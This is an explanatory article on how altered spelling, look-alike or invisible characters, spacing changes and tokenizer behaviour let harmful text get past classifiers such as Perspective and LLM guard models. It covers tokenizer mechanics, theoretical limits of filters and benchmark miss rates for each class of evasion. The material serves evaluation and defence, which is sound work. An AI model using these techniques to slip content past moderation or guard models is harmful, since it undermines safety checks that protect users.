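# How altered spelling and tokenization defeat text classifiers, and how to document the known limits

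## What a text classifier does and how it can miss altered text

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text a score for a category such as spam, hate speech or self-harm. A higher score means that the text more closely resembles the model's training examples for that category. Platforms, mail providers and AI companies use classifiers because they receive far more text than people could check. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. Changing a text's spelling, characters or spacing may lower its score even though the person or language model receiving it can still understand the message.

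Comment sections, social platforms and mail systems use classifiers of this sort. One of the best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text sent by other programs. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. AI companies also use classifiers to screen what users write to a language model and what the model writes back. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the one OpenAI built for this purpose.

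A commercial moderation service usually returns scores, and the customer chooses the threshold and the action that follows, which may be deletion, a temporary hold, a warning label or review by a human moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in its audit of five such services. Customers therefore depend on the provider's documentation, as do researchers. Among the 241 papers on Perspective in the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, 50 used the service to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data for a model. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its published documentation omitted. Anyone unaware of the limit would have assumed that a low score on a long comment applied to the whole comment.

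### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score between 0 and 1 is often not a probability, even though it looks like one. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score on a real site are toxic.

Harmful text is rare on real services. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of a sample of user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. The table below uses a million messages, of which 0.04% are harmful. The numbers of flagged messages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

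| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless | 9,996 | 989,604 | 999,600 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 320 of 400, or 80%. The 80 it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 9,996 of 999,600, or 1%, which means about 31 false alarms for every harmful message found. Lowering the threshold would raise both recall and the number of false alarms, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For e-mail, Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, considered a lost legitimate message far worse than a spam message in the inbox, and weighted the two errors ten to one in his own calculation. A service that screens for self-harm might well treat a missed message as the worse error.

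Now suppose the senders of half the harmful messages alter their spelling, and the classifier catches 50 of those 200 messages instead of 160. Recall falls from 80% to 52.5%, while the false positive rate does not change. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, falls only from 98.99% to 98.98%, so a provider who tracks only accuracy would not notice the drop in recall.

Unlike the figures above, AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful text scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one. A classifier can have a good AUC and still have very poor recall at a particular threshold. In the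 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective reached an AUC of 82.9% on ToxiGen, a dataset of veiled and partly machine-written hate speech with harmless counterparts. It ranked the sentences fairly well, but the threshold used in the test was too high for them, so it missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences while wrongly flagging 1.2% of the others.

Suppose a classifier flags text that scores above 0.7. If an alteration lowers a harmful message's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the message may still score higher than most harmless ones, and the operator can catch it by lowering the threshold, though this will cause more false alarms. If the alteration lowers the score to 0.05, the message scores about the same as harmless ones, and no usable threshold will catch it. The operator cannot predict from an AUC measured on clean text which of these will happen.

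### When an alteration counts as evasion

For most classifiers, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and the model computes with numbers that stand for those tokens. "Garden party" may become two tokens, but with a space after every letter of "garden" it may become seven, none of which has much to do with gardens. A person can still read the word with almost no effort. A language model that receives the text after the classifier may use a different tokenizer, which can split the same characters differently.

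Developers know about this problem. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described fixed token vocabularies as vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and obfuscation. They built a version of Perspective that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Markov and colleagues reduced texts to the few tokens that accounted for the OpenAI model's score, and found that a word written with spaces between its letters had been reduced to a meaningless fragment. They list typing errors and adversarial inputs among their model's weaknesses.

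A lower score alone does not make an evasion. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The surface form of the text changes, that is, its characters, spacing or spelling, while the message stays the same.
2. The score, which lay above the threshold for the original text, falls below it.
3. The reader still understands the text.

Altering a text doesn't help the sender if the original already scored below the threshold, since the classifier had missed it anyway, or if nobody can read the result. Many experiments report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when someone alters the text. A flip rate doesn't measure whether people can still read the altered text, so it can count gibberish as a success.

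*Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) compared the words that reach the mail filter with the words that the recipient sees. In 186 of the e-mails, the senders had put extra characters inside spam-like words and hidden those characters from the recipient. An overall comparison can easily miss this kind of concealment because the two word lists may differ by only a few entries.

Classifiers also miss harmful text in ordinary spelling, which is a separate problem. Examples include politely worded insults and implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, irony or metaphor, without slurs or threats. Perspective's 75.4% miss rate on ToxiGen is a failure of this kind, because the spelling was not disguised. On longer, explicit comments from the Civil Comments dataset, it missed 20.9%. The auditors urge caution with ToxiGen because it is partly synthetic, but they also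 found high miss rates on a set of human-written implicit hate speech (55% for Perspective). Disguised spelling and implicit harm need different fixes, so a provider that counts both as "evasion" will not know which fix it needs. Normalization, which rewrites text into a standard form before the classifier receives it, may undo a disguise, but it does not help when the sender spelled the sentence correctly.

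### From spam filters to guard models

Disguised words became a routine problem with spam. Simple rules caught early junk mail because its subject lines were predictable. Fawcett writes that when filters began searching the message body for telltale phrases, spammers put stray punctuation and invisible formatting code inside the words. Most people could still recognise the phrases, but simple word matching no longer detected them. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) places some of these tricks at the preprocessing stage, when the filter splits the message into tokens before judging whether it is spam.

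The programmer Paul Graham gave an unusually complete account of a filter that learns. In Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, each token has a spam probability, computed from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. For a new message the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)}$$

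The filter treats the message as spam if $P$ exceeds 0.9. It assigns new tokens a spam probability of 0.4, on the reasoning that spam words tend to be familiar.

In a toy example, a filter against unwanted flower adverts receives a message with three tokens, "tulip" with a probability of 0.99, "sale" with 0.80 and "tonight" with 0.20. The last two cancel out, so $P$ is 0.99 and the filter catches the message. If the sender instead writes "tul1p", a token absent from the filter's training data, $P$ falls to 0.4 and the message gets through, though recipients can still tell what is for sale.

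But the disguise stops working once "tul1p" has appeared several times in spam and never in legitimate mail, because its spam probability then also rises to 0.99. Graham noted that a disguised spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the plain word, because legitimate senders have no reason to use it. He reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives. However, the filter was trained and tested on one person's mail, and he did not consider the problem solved, because spam evolves.

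In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool linear spam classifiers (models that add up a weight for each word) and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. From 2005, spammers put their text in attached images. Filter makers responded with text-recognition software, and spammers then added noise to the images.

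In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard model, which is a classifier that screens a language model's input or output. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, explain that they did not reuse the tools for online comments because those tools did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, enforced one fixed policy and ran on small models. Llama Guard is itself a language model. It receives a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first token is the score, so thresholds, recall and false positives apply as before.

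In January, *Defensive M2S* (2026) described guards built on language models as the dominant approach. *TRACE* (2026), published in August, tested 18 guard models, and at least one of them, Alibaba's Octopus, also judges the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Perspective is being retired and will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A guard model still works on tokens. To save money, developers may also choose a guard that is weaker than the model it protects. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, mainly because it is cheaper to run.

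### Typing errors, disguise and adaptive attack

Most odd spelling is not meant to deceive. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews decades of work on misspelling and finds that people read misspelt text with little effort, even when the inner letters of words are shuffled, while language software often loses accuracy. Some people misspell words deliberately for emphasis or to mark themselves as members of a group, and others do it to get past a moderation tool or spam filter.

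It is seldom possible to tell from the text alone whether a change was intentional. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022), a study from Facebook and New York University, sorts intentional and unintentional changes into the same ten types. "Gardne" could be a typo or a deliberate change. The right test depends on how the text came about.

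Typing errors fall on harmful and harmless words alike, so a tester can imitate them with random or commonly observed misspellings and report an average. Someone who disguises a text changes the words that seem likely to trigger the classifier, often with a trick that others have used, so a collection of known tricks is a fair test of such disguises. An adaptive attacker sends a text, observes whether it passes, and tries again with another change. Biggio and Roli group such attackers by what they know, from full access to the model and its training data to only its answers to queries. They point out that even an attacker with only the answers knows what the classifier is for and has some idea of which changes are worth trying.

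If one altered version of a text has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty versions will pass is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, 90% recall on a fixed list of altered texts does not mean 90% protection against someone who can keep trying new versions. Biggio and Roli recommend that developers simulate attacks of increasing strength before release and plot how accuracy declines. The classifier that is most accurate on clean text may become less accurate than another as the attack grows stronger.

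## Theory: why a small change of spelling can change the score

In Graham's filter of 2002, a disguised word such as "tul1p" was one new token. Most language models, and the classifiers built on them, instead use tokenizers with a fixed vocabulary of whole words, parts of words and single characters. These tokenizers split any word that isn't in the vocabulary into smaller entries that are. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) already called this subword method near-universal. A misspelt word therefore reaches the classifier as several familiar fragments, each with associations that the classifier has learned from other words.

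### Three tokenizers and the word "refund"

The fragments a tokenizer produces depend on its rule. As an example, consider a toy vocabulary that contains the 26 lower-case letters and seven longer pieces: "un", "und", "fund", "re", "refund", "fu" and "ref". The altered word is "refumd", with an m in place of the n in "refund".

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that translation software could handle words it had never seen. The algorithm first splits every word in a large body of text into characters. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring characters or tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until it has made the number of merges the developer chose. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split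 into several.

To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the learned merges by priority, earliest first. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) defines standard BPE the same way. Suppose the toy vocabulary came from the seven merges in this table.

| Merge, in learned order | "refund" | "refumd" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | r-e-f-u-n-d | r-e-f-u-m-d |
| 1. u + n | r-e-f-un-d | no change |
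| 2. un + d | r-e-f-und | no change |
| 3. f + und | r-e-fund | no change |
| 4. r + e | re-fund | re-f-u-m-d |
| 5. re + fund | refund | no change |
| 6. f + u | no change | re-fu-m-d |
| 7. re + f | no change | no change |

The correctly spelt word becomes one token, but the misspelt one becomes four. Merge 1 cannot apply without the n. Merges 2, 3 and 5 each use the result of an earlier merge, so they cannot apply either. Only "re" still forms, because the misspelling does not change its letters.

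BPE implementations differ in detail. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) compares the rules of two common libraries. SentencePiece searches for the highest-priority merge after every step, while HuggingFace's version applies one merge wherever it fits before moving to another. The two can produce different tokens from the same merge list, but the paper proves that they agree whenever every merge part longer than one symbol is itself the product of an earlier merge. Lists learned from text in the usual way have this property. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 departs further from standard BPE, since it ignores the merge rules for any string already in its vocabulary.

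WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's language model BERT, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word and repeats the search on the remainder, instead of replaying merges as BPE does. BERT marks pieces from inside a word with two hash signs, so "fund" at the start of a word and "##fund" further in are separate entries. In this example, the toy vocabulary has every piece in both forms. For "refund", the longest match is the whole word. For "refumd", the tokenizer finds no entry for "refumd", "refum" or "refu", so it takes "ref" and then the last three letters one at a time, which gives "ref", "##u", "##m" and "##d". With the same vocabulary and typing error, BPE kept "re" and "fu".

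If any part of a word matches no entry in the vocabulary, WordPiece discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. Song and colleagues give the example of "abcz" with a vocabulary that covers a, b and c but not a z in that position, so the entire word becomes unknown. A letter from another alphabet can have the same effect if the vocabulary lacks it. Some tokenizers avoid this by including all 256 possible bytes in the vocabulary, a method called byte fallback that Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *TokSuite*. These tokenizers convert an unfamiliar letter into byte tokens and keep the rest of the word in some form.

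The third method, Unigram, comes from Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. Each vocabulary entry has a probability, estimated from training text. The method treats tokens as independent, so the probability of a segmentation (a way of cutting the text into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_M$) is a product:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_M) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_M)$$

The tokenizer outputs the segmentation with the highest product, which a standard search procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds without listing every candidate. In the toy vocabulary, let "refund" have a probability of 0.002, "re" 0.02, "fund" and "fu" 0.004 each, "un" and "und" 0.003 each, "ref" 0.001, and every letter of the two words 0.01. (The other letters share the rest.) For the intact word, the single token wins with 0.002 against 0.00008 for the runner-up, re-fund. The misspelt word has five possible segmentations:

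| Segmentation of "refumd" | Probability |
|---|---|
| re-fu-m-d | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ref-u-m-d | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| re-f-u-m-d | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| r-e-fu-m-d | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| r-e-f-u-m-d | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Unigram produces the same split as BPE here only because of the token probabilities. If "ref" had a probability above 0.008, Unigram would split the word as ref-u-m-d, as WordPiece did.

A word that splits into several tokens has not necessarily been disguised. Berglund and van der Merwe show that GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, splits the ordinary words "aboard" and "vessel" into ab-oard and ves-sel. Some misspellings, on the other hand, stay whole. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web text with many instances of "teh" is likely to have a token for it. A common typing error may therefore be a single token that the classifier has learned well, while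 an unusual alteration of the same length splits the word into fragments.

Adding a space has a different effect from changing a letter, because most tokenizers first split the text at spaces. WordPiece also splits it at punctuation. No token can cross such a boundary, so "ref und" cannot become the token "refund" under any list of merges. The same boundaries usually stop an error in one word from changing the tokens of neighbouring words. Berglund and van der Merwe note that Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. In those languages, a change could alter tokens beyond the word in which it occurs.

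### From fragments to a lower score

A toy spam filter is enough to show how a new segmentation lowers a score. It adds up a weight $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the message, subtracts 2, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t - 2\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The threshold is 0.5, so the filter flags a message when the weights add up to more than 2. The word "refund" occurred mostly in spam in the training data, so it received a weight of 3. The piece "re" also begins "reply" and "rest", and "fu" begins "full", so training gave them only 0.1 each. The single letters "m" and "d" received 0.

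A message that consists of the intact word scores $\sigma(3-2) = 0.73$, and the filter flags it. With "refumd", the token weights add up to 0.2, so the score is $\sigma(0.2-2) = 0.14$ and the message passes. The filter still weighs each token correctly, but the misspelling has removed the token with weight 3.

How much the misspelling matters depends on the rest of the message. With two more words, weighted 1.0 and 0.9, the intact message scores 0.95 and the misspelt one scores 0.52, which is still just above the threshold, so someone who wants to get below it has to alter another word.

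The toy filter's mistake would also be hard to correct by training. Graham's filter only had to raise the probability of one token, "tul1p". Here, training would have to raise the weights of "re", "fu", "m" and "d". Adding 0.5 to each brings "refumd" to 2.2, which is enough to flag it. But a harmless message with four separate "re" tokens and no other weighted tokens would then reach 2.4 and be flagged too. A filter that only adds the weights of fragments cannot give a particular sequence of them its own weight.

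A neural network that uses context can learn to treat the sequence re-fu-m-d as a variant of "refund" without changing how it treats "reply". It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and its attention layers then adjust each vector using the others, so the sequence can end up with its own representation. The network can also use neighbouring words as clues, such as "money" in "We will refumd your money within five days". Steger and colleagues cite studies in which language models had learned the spelling of their tokens without ever receiving individual letters, and others which suggest that models reassemble fragments into something like an internal vocabulary of words. Larger models were generally better at the spelling task.

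The network has to learn from examples that two token sequences mean the same thing. Kudo lists five ways to encode "Hello World" with one vocabulary. One is the three numbers 13586, 137 and 255, another is 320, 7363 and 255, and a translation model handles these as completely different inputs. Altıntaş and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a tokenizer cuts "dogs" into "dog" and "s". The model can then reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it must combine the two parts correctly. A classifier whose training data contain few misspelt harmful messages has had little chance to learn such combinations. If the data contain many, odd fragments may even raise the score, as disguised spellings did in Graham's mail. The size of the change in a real classifier's score, and sometimes its direction, therefore has to be measured.

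There is good evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model handles altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, and found that resistance to altered text depended more on the tokenizer's design than on the model's size or the length of its training. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, so the finding applies to classifiers only by analogy. The models also trained on unequal amounts of text, because each received 100 billion tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into a token than others. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which works on single bytes, trained on about 100 gigabytes, while the model with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma-2 trained on 471. The ByT5 model was still among the most robust, which cannot be explained by more training text.

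### One text, many segmentations

A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between neighbours, and each gap either is or is not a token boundary. The string therefore has at most $2^{n-1}$ segmentations, which is 32 for the six letters of "refund" and 524,288 for 20 characters. It reaches this maximum only if the vocabulary contains every possible piece of the string. The toy vocabulary allows 14 segmentations of "refund" and, as the table of probabilities showed, five of "refumd".

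A tokenizer normally produces only one of these segmentations, which Steger and colleagues call the canonical tokenization. In their example, "revolution" is a single token, though the same vocabulary also allows re-v-ol-ution or ten separate letters. Training text usually passes through the same tokenizer, so the model learns almost entirely from canonical sequences. An unusual segmentation can cause the model to make errors even when every character of the text is unchanged.

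To exploit this directly, a person needs access to the token input, either by running the model on their own computer or through an interface that accepts token numbers. An ordinary text box, such as a comment form, accepts characters that the provider's tokenizer then splits, so users can change the tokens only by changing the text. Experiments that re-segment intact text therefore measure a related weakness, and their error rates do not transfer to misspellings. A service that accepts token numbers can, at least in principle, fix the problem simply by converting them back into text and running its own tokenizer again, which restores the canonical sequence. This does not help with "refumd", because its four fragments are already the canonical tokenization of the misspelt word.

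### A bound on how far changed tokens can move the output

Steger and colleagues also offer a mathematical limit on the effect of changed tokens. Let $f$ be the model without its tokenizer, so that it takes tokens and returns an output. For a text $x$, let $B(x,\varepsilon)$ be the set of alternative segmentations that differ from the normal one by at most $k$ token edits. The adversarial risk is the largest change in output that any of these alternatives can cause, averaged over texts:

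$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon[f] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sup_{\tilde{x} \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \text{dist}\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The theorem puts this risk at no more than

$$\gamma = C_1\,C_2\,\sqrt{2k}\;\|W\|\,\Big(\frac{d}{d-1}\Big)^2$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of token vectors, $\|W\|$ measures how much $W$ can stretch its input, and $d$ is the length of each vector. $C_1$ and $C_2$ combine the same kind of measure for the attention layer and the layers after it.

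The theorem assumes that the model is a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with a single layer, that the outputs of its activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside the network) never change by more than their inputs do, and that the token vectors stay within a fixed size. The first assumption is the furthest from practice, since current language models and guards have many layers, and bounds of this type usually become much looser as layers are added.

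The proof bounds the effect of a token change at each stage of the model. The input is a grid with one column per token, and each column has a 1 in that token's row and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token moves the 1 to another row, which changes the column by $\sqrt{2}$ in distance. Replacing $k$ tokens changes the grid by at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The token vectors can magnify this change by at most $\|W\|$, and the rest of the model by at most the remaining factors.

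The bound grows with the square root of the number of changed tokens, so four times as many changes only double it. Suppose that $f$ returned the score directly, that the bound for one changed token were 0.1, and that it held for every text. A message with a score of 0.73 and a threshold of 0.5 has a margin of 0.23. Changing up to five tokens could not flip the decision, since $0.1\sqrt{5}$ is about 0.22. With six, the bound rises to about 0.24 and exceeds the margin, so a flip is no longer ruled out, though the decision may still stay the same. An upper bound describes the worst case, so a high one does not prove that a model is fragile.

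The formula has no term for letters, so applying it to a misspelling means running the tokenizer on both versions and counting the tokens that differ. That count doesn't track how many letters changed or whether the meaning did. Changing "fund" to "find" changes the meaning but probably replaces only one token in a typical English vocabulary. Changing "refund" to "refumd" turns one token into four, though any reader still understands the word.

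The theorem does not really cover that second case either. It concerns different segmentations of an unchanged text, and its proof compares the two grids column by column, which suits replacements. When one token becomes four, every later token moves three columns to the right. The edit distance counts only a few insertions, whereas a column-by-column comparison may find a difference at almost every later position. The proof does not deal with this shift, which also arises for most re-segmentations. The proof's version of $C_1$ also contains a factor $n$, the number of tokens in the text, that the statement of the theorem lacks. If the factor belongs there, the guarantee weakens as texts get longer.

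Steger and colleagues take the result as support for training with random segmentations. But the formula does not include the training method, so such training could improve the bound only by reducing the norms of the weights. For a provider, the theorem is best read as an argument that sensitivity depends on the number of changed tokens and on the network's weights. It does not estimate how often misspelt text gets past a classifier.

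### What theory says about filters in general

Two groups of theorists have studied what an external filter can guarantee, including when the filter is a guard model weaker than the language model it protects. Their results concern the worst input an adversary could construct. They do not put an upper limit on recall for misspelt words, many of which a spelling corrector could repair.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some language models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that is substantially faster than the model. Some prompts make such a model produce harmful output, but the filter cannot distinguish them from harmless prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. The proof also assumes that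 the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings when it is in use, and that it lets ordinary prompts through with high probability. Without the last condition, a filter could catch every harmful prompt by rejecting all prompts.

The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built a special model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, so they have not shown that any deployed model has the property. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them. That is a reason to be cautious about claims of complete protection, but it does not show how likely a failure is. Further theorems in the paper cover any filter with a feasible running time, however strong, but they rely on the less realistic assumption that the model cooperates with the malicious user.

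Filtering the model's outputs does not remove the difficulty. According to another of their theorems, for every language model there is a second model with a similar running time whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result again requires time-lock puzzles, and a definition of harm that the filter cannot evaluate directly. They say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise from the text, as with a slur or a crude threat.

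In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier described limits that do not depend on the filter being weaker. They define semantic filtering as judging a text by what it means or does, rather than by which strings it contains. Their first result applies a classical theorem of computer science that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour belongs to a permitted set. The same limit applies to a filter that must judge arbitrary code by its effects. The theorem requires unlimited memory and input length, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real systems.

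The paper's second result does hold for texts of limited length, but it covers only outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer on request, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which transformation the user knows. It also requires the filter to treat a transformed text as forbidden whenever the original is. Under these conditions, the only consistent policies are to allow every output or none. According to the paper, existing models may not meet the first assumption because they often make mistakes in arithmetic, though access to a code interpreter could fix this.

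Only the assumption about the user's knowledge is relevant to altered spelling. A reader who recovers "refund" from "refumd" also reverses a transformation, but a very simple one that a filter can often reverse too. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and add measures that do not depend on recognising every forbidden text, such as access controls and user monitoring.

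## Controlled tests: which changes make classifiers fail

Researchers use controlled tests to measure how often a word like "refumd" gets past a given classifier, because they can't work this out from theory alone. They take texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, alter only the surface form, and run the same classifier at the same threshold on both versions.

### How a controlled test works

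Suppose a classifier flags 400 of 500 harmful messages. A tester then puts a typing error into every message, and the classifier misses 110 of those 400 but flags 10 that it had missed before. Recall falls from 80% to 60%. The flip rate, which counts changes in both directions, is 120 out of 500, or 24%. Topic, wording and length are the same in both versions, so the typing errors must have caused the difference.

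A controlled test needs to alter harmless texts as well as harmful ones, because if only the harmful texts are altered, a classifier that flags all odd spelling will look perfect. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing toxic and neutral Korean sentences and applying the same alterations to both. Its dataset, KOTOX, contains 6,882 altered pairs made from 2,294 original ones.

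Where the change falls in the text also matters. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the words that a Chinese post's label depended on, such as an insult. They then altered only those words, only the surrounding text, or both, and compared each version with the original.

The altered text must also stay readable. Wang and colleagues showed two annotators 572 altered characters without context, and the annotators correctly identified the original in 99% of their answers. For KOTOX, three native speakers restored 500 altered sentences. Their versions scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences two texts share.

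The evidence that people can still read the altered text is weaker for Polish. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn et al., 2025) compared original and altered texts using HerBERT, a Polish language model, and found an average similarity of 97.6%. But HerBERT is also the basis of the classifier that did best in the paper's test, so the alterations may simply have little effect on HerBERT, which wouldn't show that people can read them.

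Studies also differ in how many kinds of change they mix. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate set of English sentences for each kind of spelling change, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to ten more languages. A low score on one of these sets points to one kind of change. Each KOTOX sentence combines two to four kinds, and each PL-Guard text received between 1 and 20 random edits. Mixed changes may be closer to real text, but they make it hard to tell which change caused a failure. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) varies the amount of change instead, replacing between 5% and 30% of the letters in English texts with look-alikes.

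Controlled tests can't measure how often people use a change, because the tester inserts it. For example, a change that hides 5% of the messages containing it and occurs in one harmful message in 100 would let through ten times as many harmful messages as a change that hides half but occurs in only one in 10,000. In a test, the first change would look much less serious. The design also leaves out coded vocabulary, where a group agrees on a substitute word, because that changes the wording and not just the spelling.

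### Six evasion classes

Most of the alterations in these studies fall into a few classes. The last column of the table gives the most informative result for each class, which is not always the largest.

| Class | Mechanism | Harmless example | Step that fails | Best measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter edits | Letters swap places, drop out or repeat | "gadren", "gardn", "gaarden" | Tokenization: the word splits into fragments | Röttger and colleagues: Perspective caught 88.7% of hateful sentences with swapped letters and 74.3% with missing ones |
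| Look-alike characters and digits | A character with a different code replaces a letter | "g4rden", or "garden" with a Cyrillic a | Vocabulary lookup: the new character has a rare entry or none | Creanga and Dinu: a detector missed 41% of texts with a fifth of their letters replaced, and none before |
| Added or removed spaces and punctuation | Word boundaries appear or disappear | "g a r d e n", "gardenparty" | Splitting at spaces, before the tokenizer forms any tokens | Röttger and colleagues: Perspective caught 74.0% with added spaces and 80.1% with missing ones |
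| Invisible characters | A character without visible width sits inside a word | "garden" with a zero-width space after the r, which looks normal on screen | Text cleaning: the character stays in and breaks up the word | No separate result in HateCheck, PL-Guard, KOTOX or SinoGlyphBench |
| Change of script | Latin letters replace another script, plain letters replace accented ones, or parts replace a whole character | Polish "ogród" (garden) as "ogrod"; Chinese 好 (good) as 女子 | Learned associations: the tokens may be valid but rare in harmful training texts | Röttger and colleagues: a model caught 60.9% of hateful Arabic in Latin letters and 85.6% in accepted alternative spellings |
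| Sound-alike respelling and symbols | The word keeps its sound, or symbols surround it | "flour shop" for "flower shop"; "garden ☀ party" | Interpretation: a token belongs to another word or adds noise | Lee and colleagues: a classifier misjudged 27% of Korean sentences with sound changes and 36% with inserted symbols |

The column of failing steps shows why "misspelling" is too broad a name for the problem. The tokenizer handles "flour shop" correctly, but the classifier receives a common word with the wrong meaning. Similarly, splitting 好 into its two parts gives 女子, an ordinary word for "woman". An invisible character leaves the text looking the same on a moderator's screen, so the moderator may find no reason for the low score.

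The benchmarks lack a separate result for invisible characters, but that doesn't mean these characters are harmless. The 2024 study of concealment in e-mail found hidden characters inside spam words in real messages.

### English spelling tests and their missing baseline

HateCheck dates from 2020 and tested classifiers that are now outdated, but its design still influences the field. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 candidate abilities to test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 and wrote a test for each. After five annotators had checked every sentence, 3,728 remained, averaging about nine words.

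Five of the tests concern spelling. They contain only hateful sentences, so accuracy on them equals recall. The table compares them with two tests in ordinary spelling. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation service from Two Hat. The researchers evaluated the two BERT classifiers alongside the commercial products.

| Recall in HateCheck (%) | BERT model 1 | BERT model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
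|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling, open dislike | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary spelling, slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

The table does not show which change did the most damage, because each change was tested on a separate set of sentences and the altered sentences are not paired with their plain originals. Among the altered sets, Perspective did worst on sentences with digits, and the BERT models did worst on those with added spaces, but the sets also differed in wording. SiftNinja caught 22.5% of the sentences with added spaces and only 7.9% of those that expressed dislike in ordinary spelling. This does not mean that spaces improved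 it, since the two sets contained different words and SiftNinja did far better on slurs than on other hateful language. Perspective's 68.2% is also hard to interpret without the matching plain sentences, because Perspective caught only 66.0% of correctly spelled slurs.

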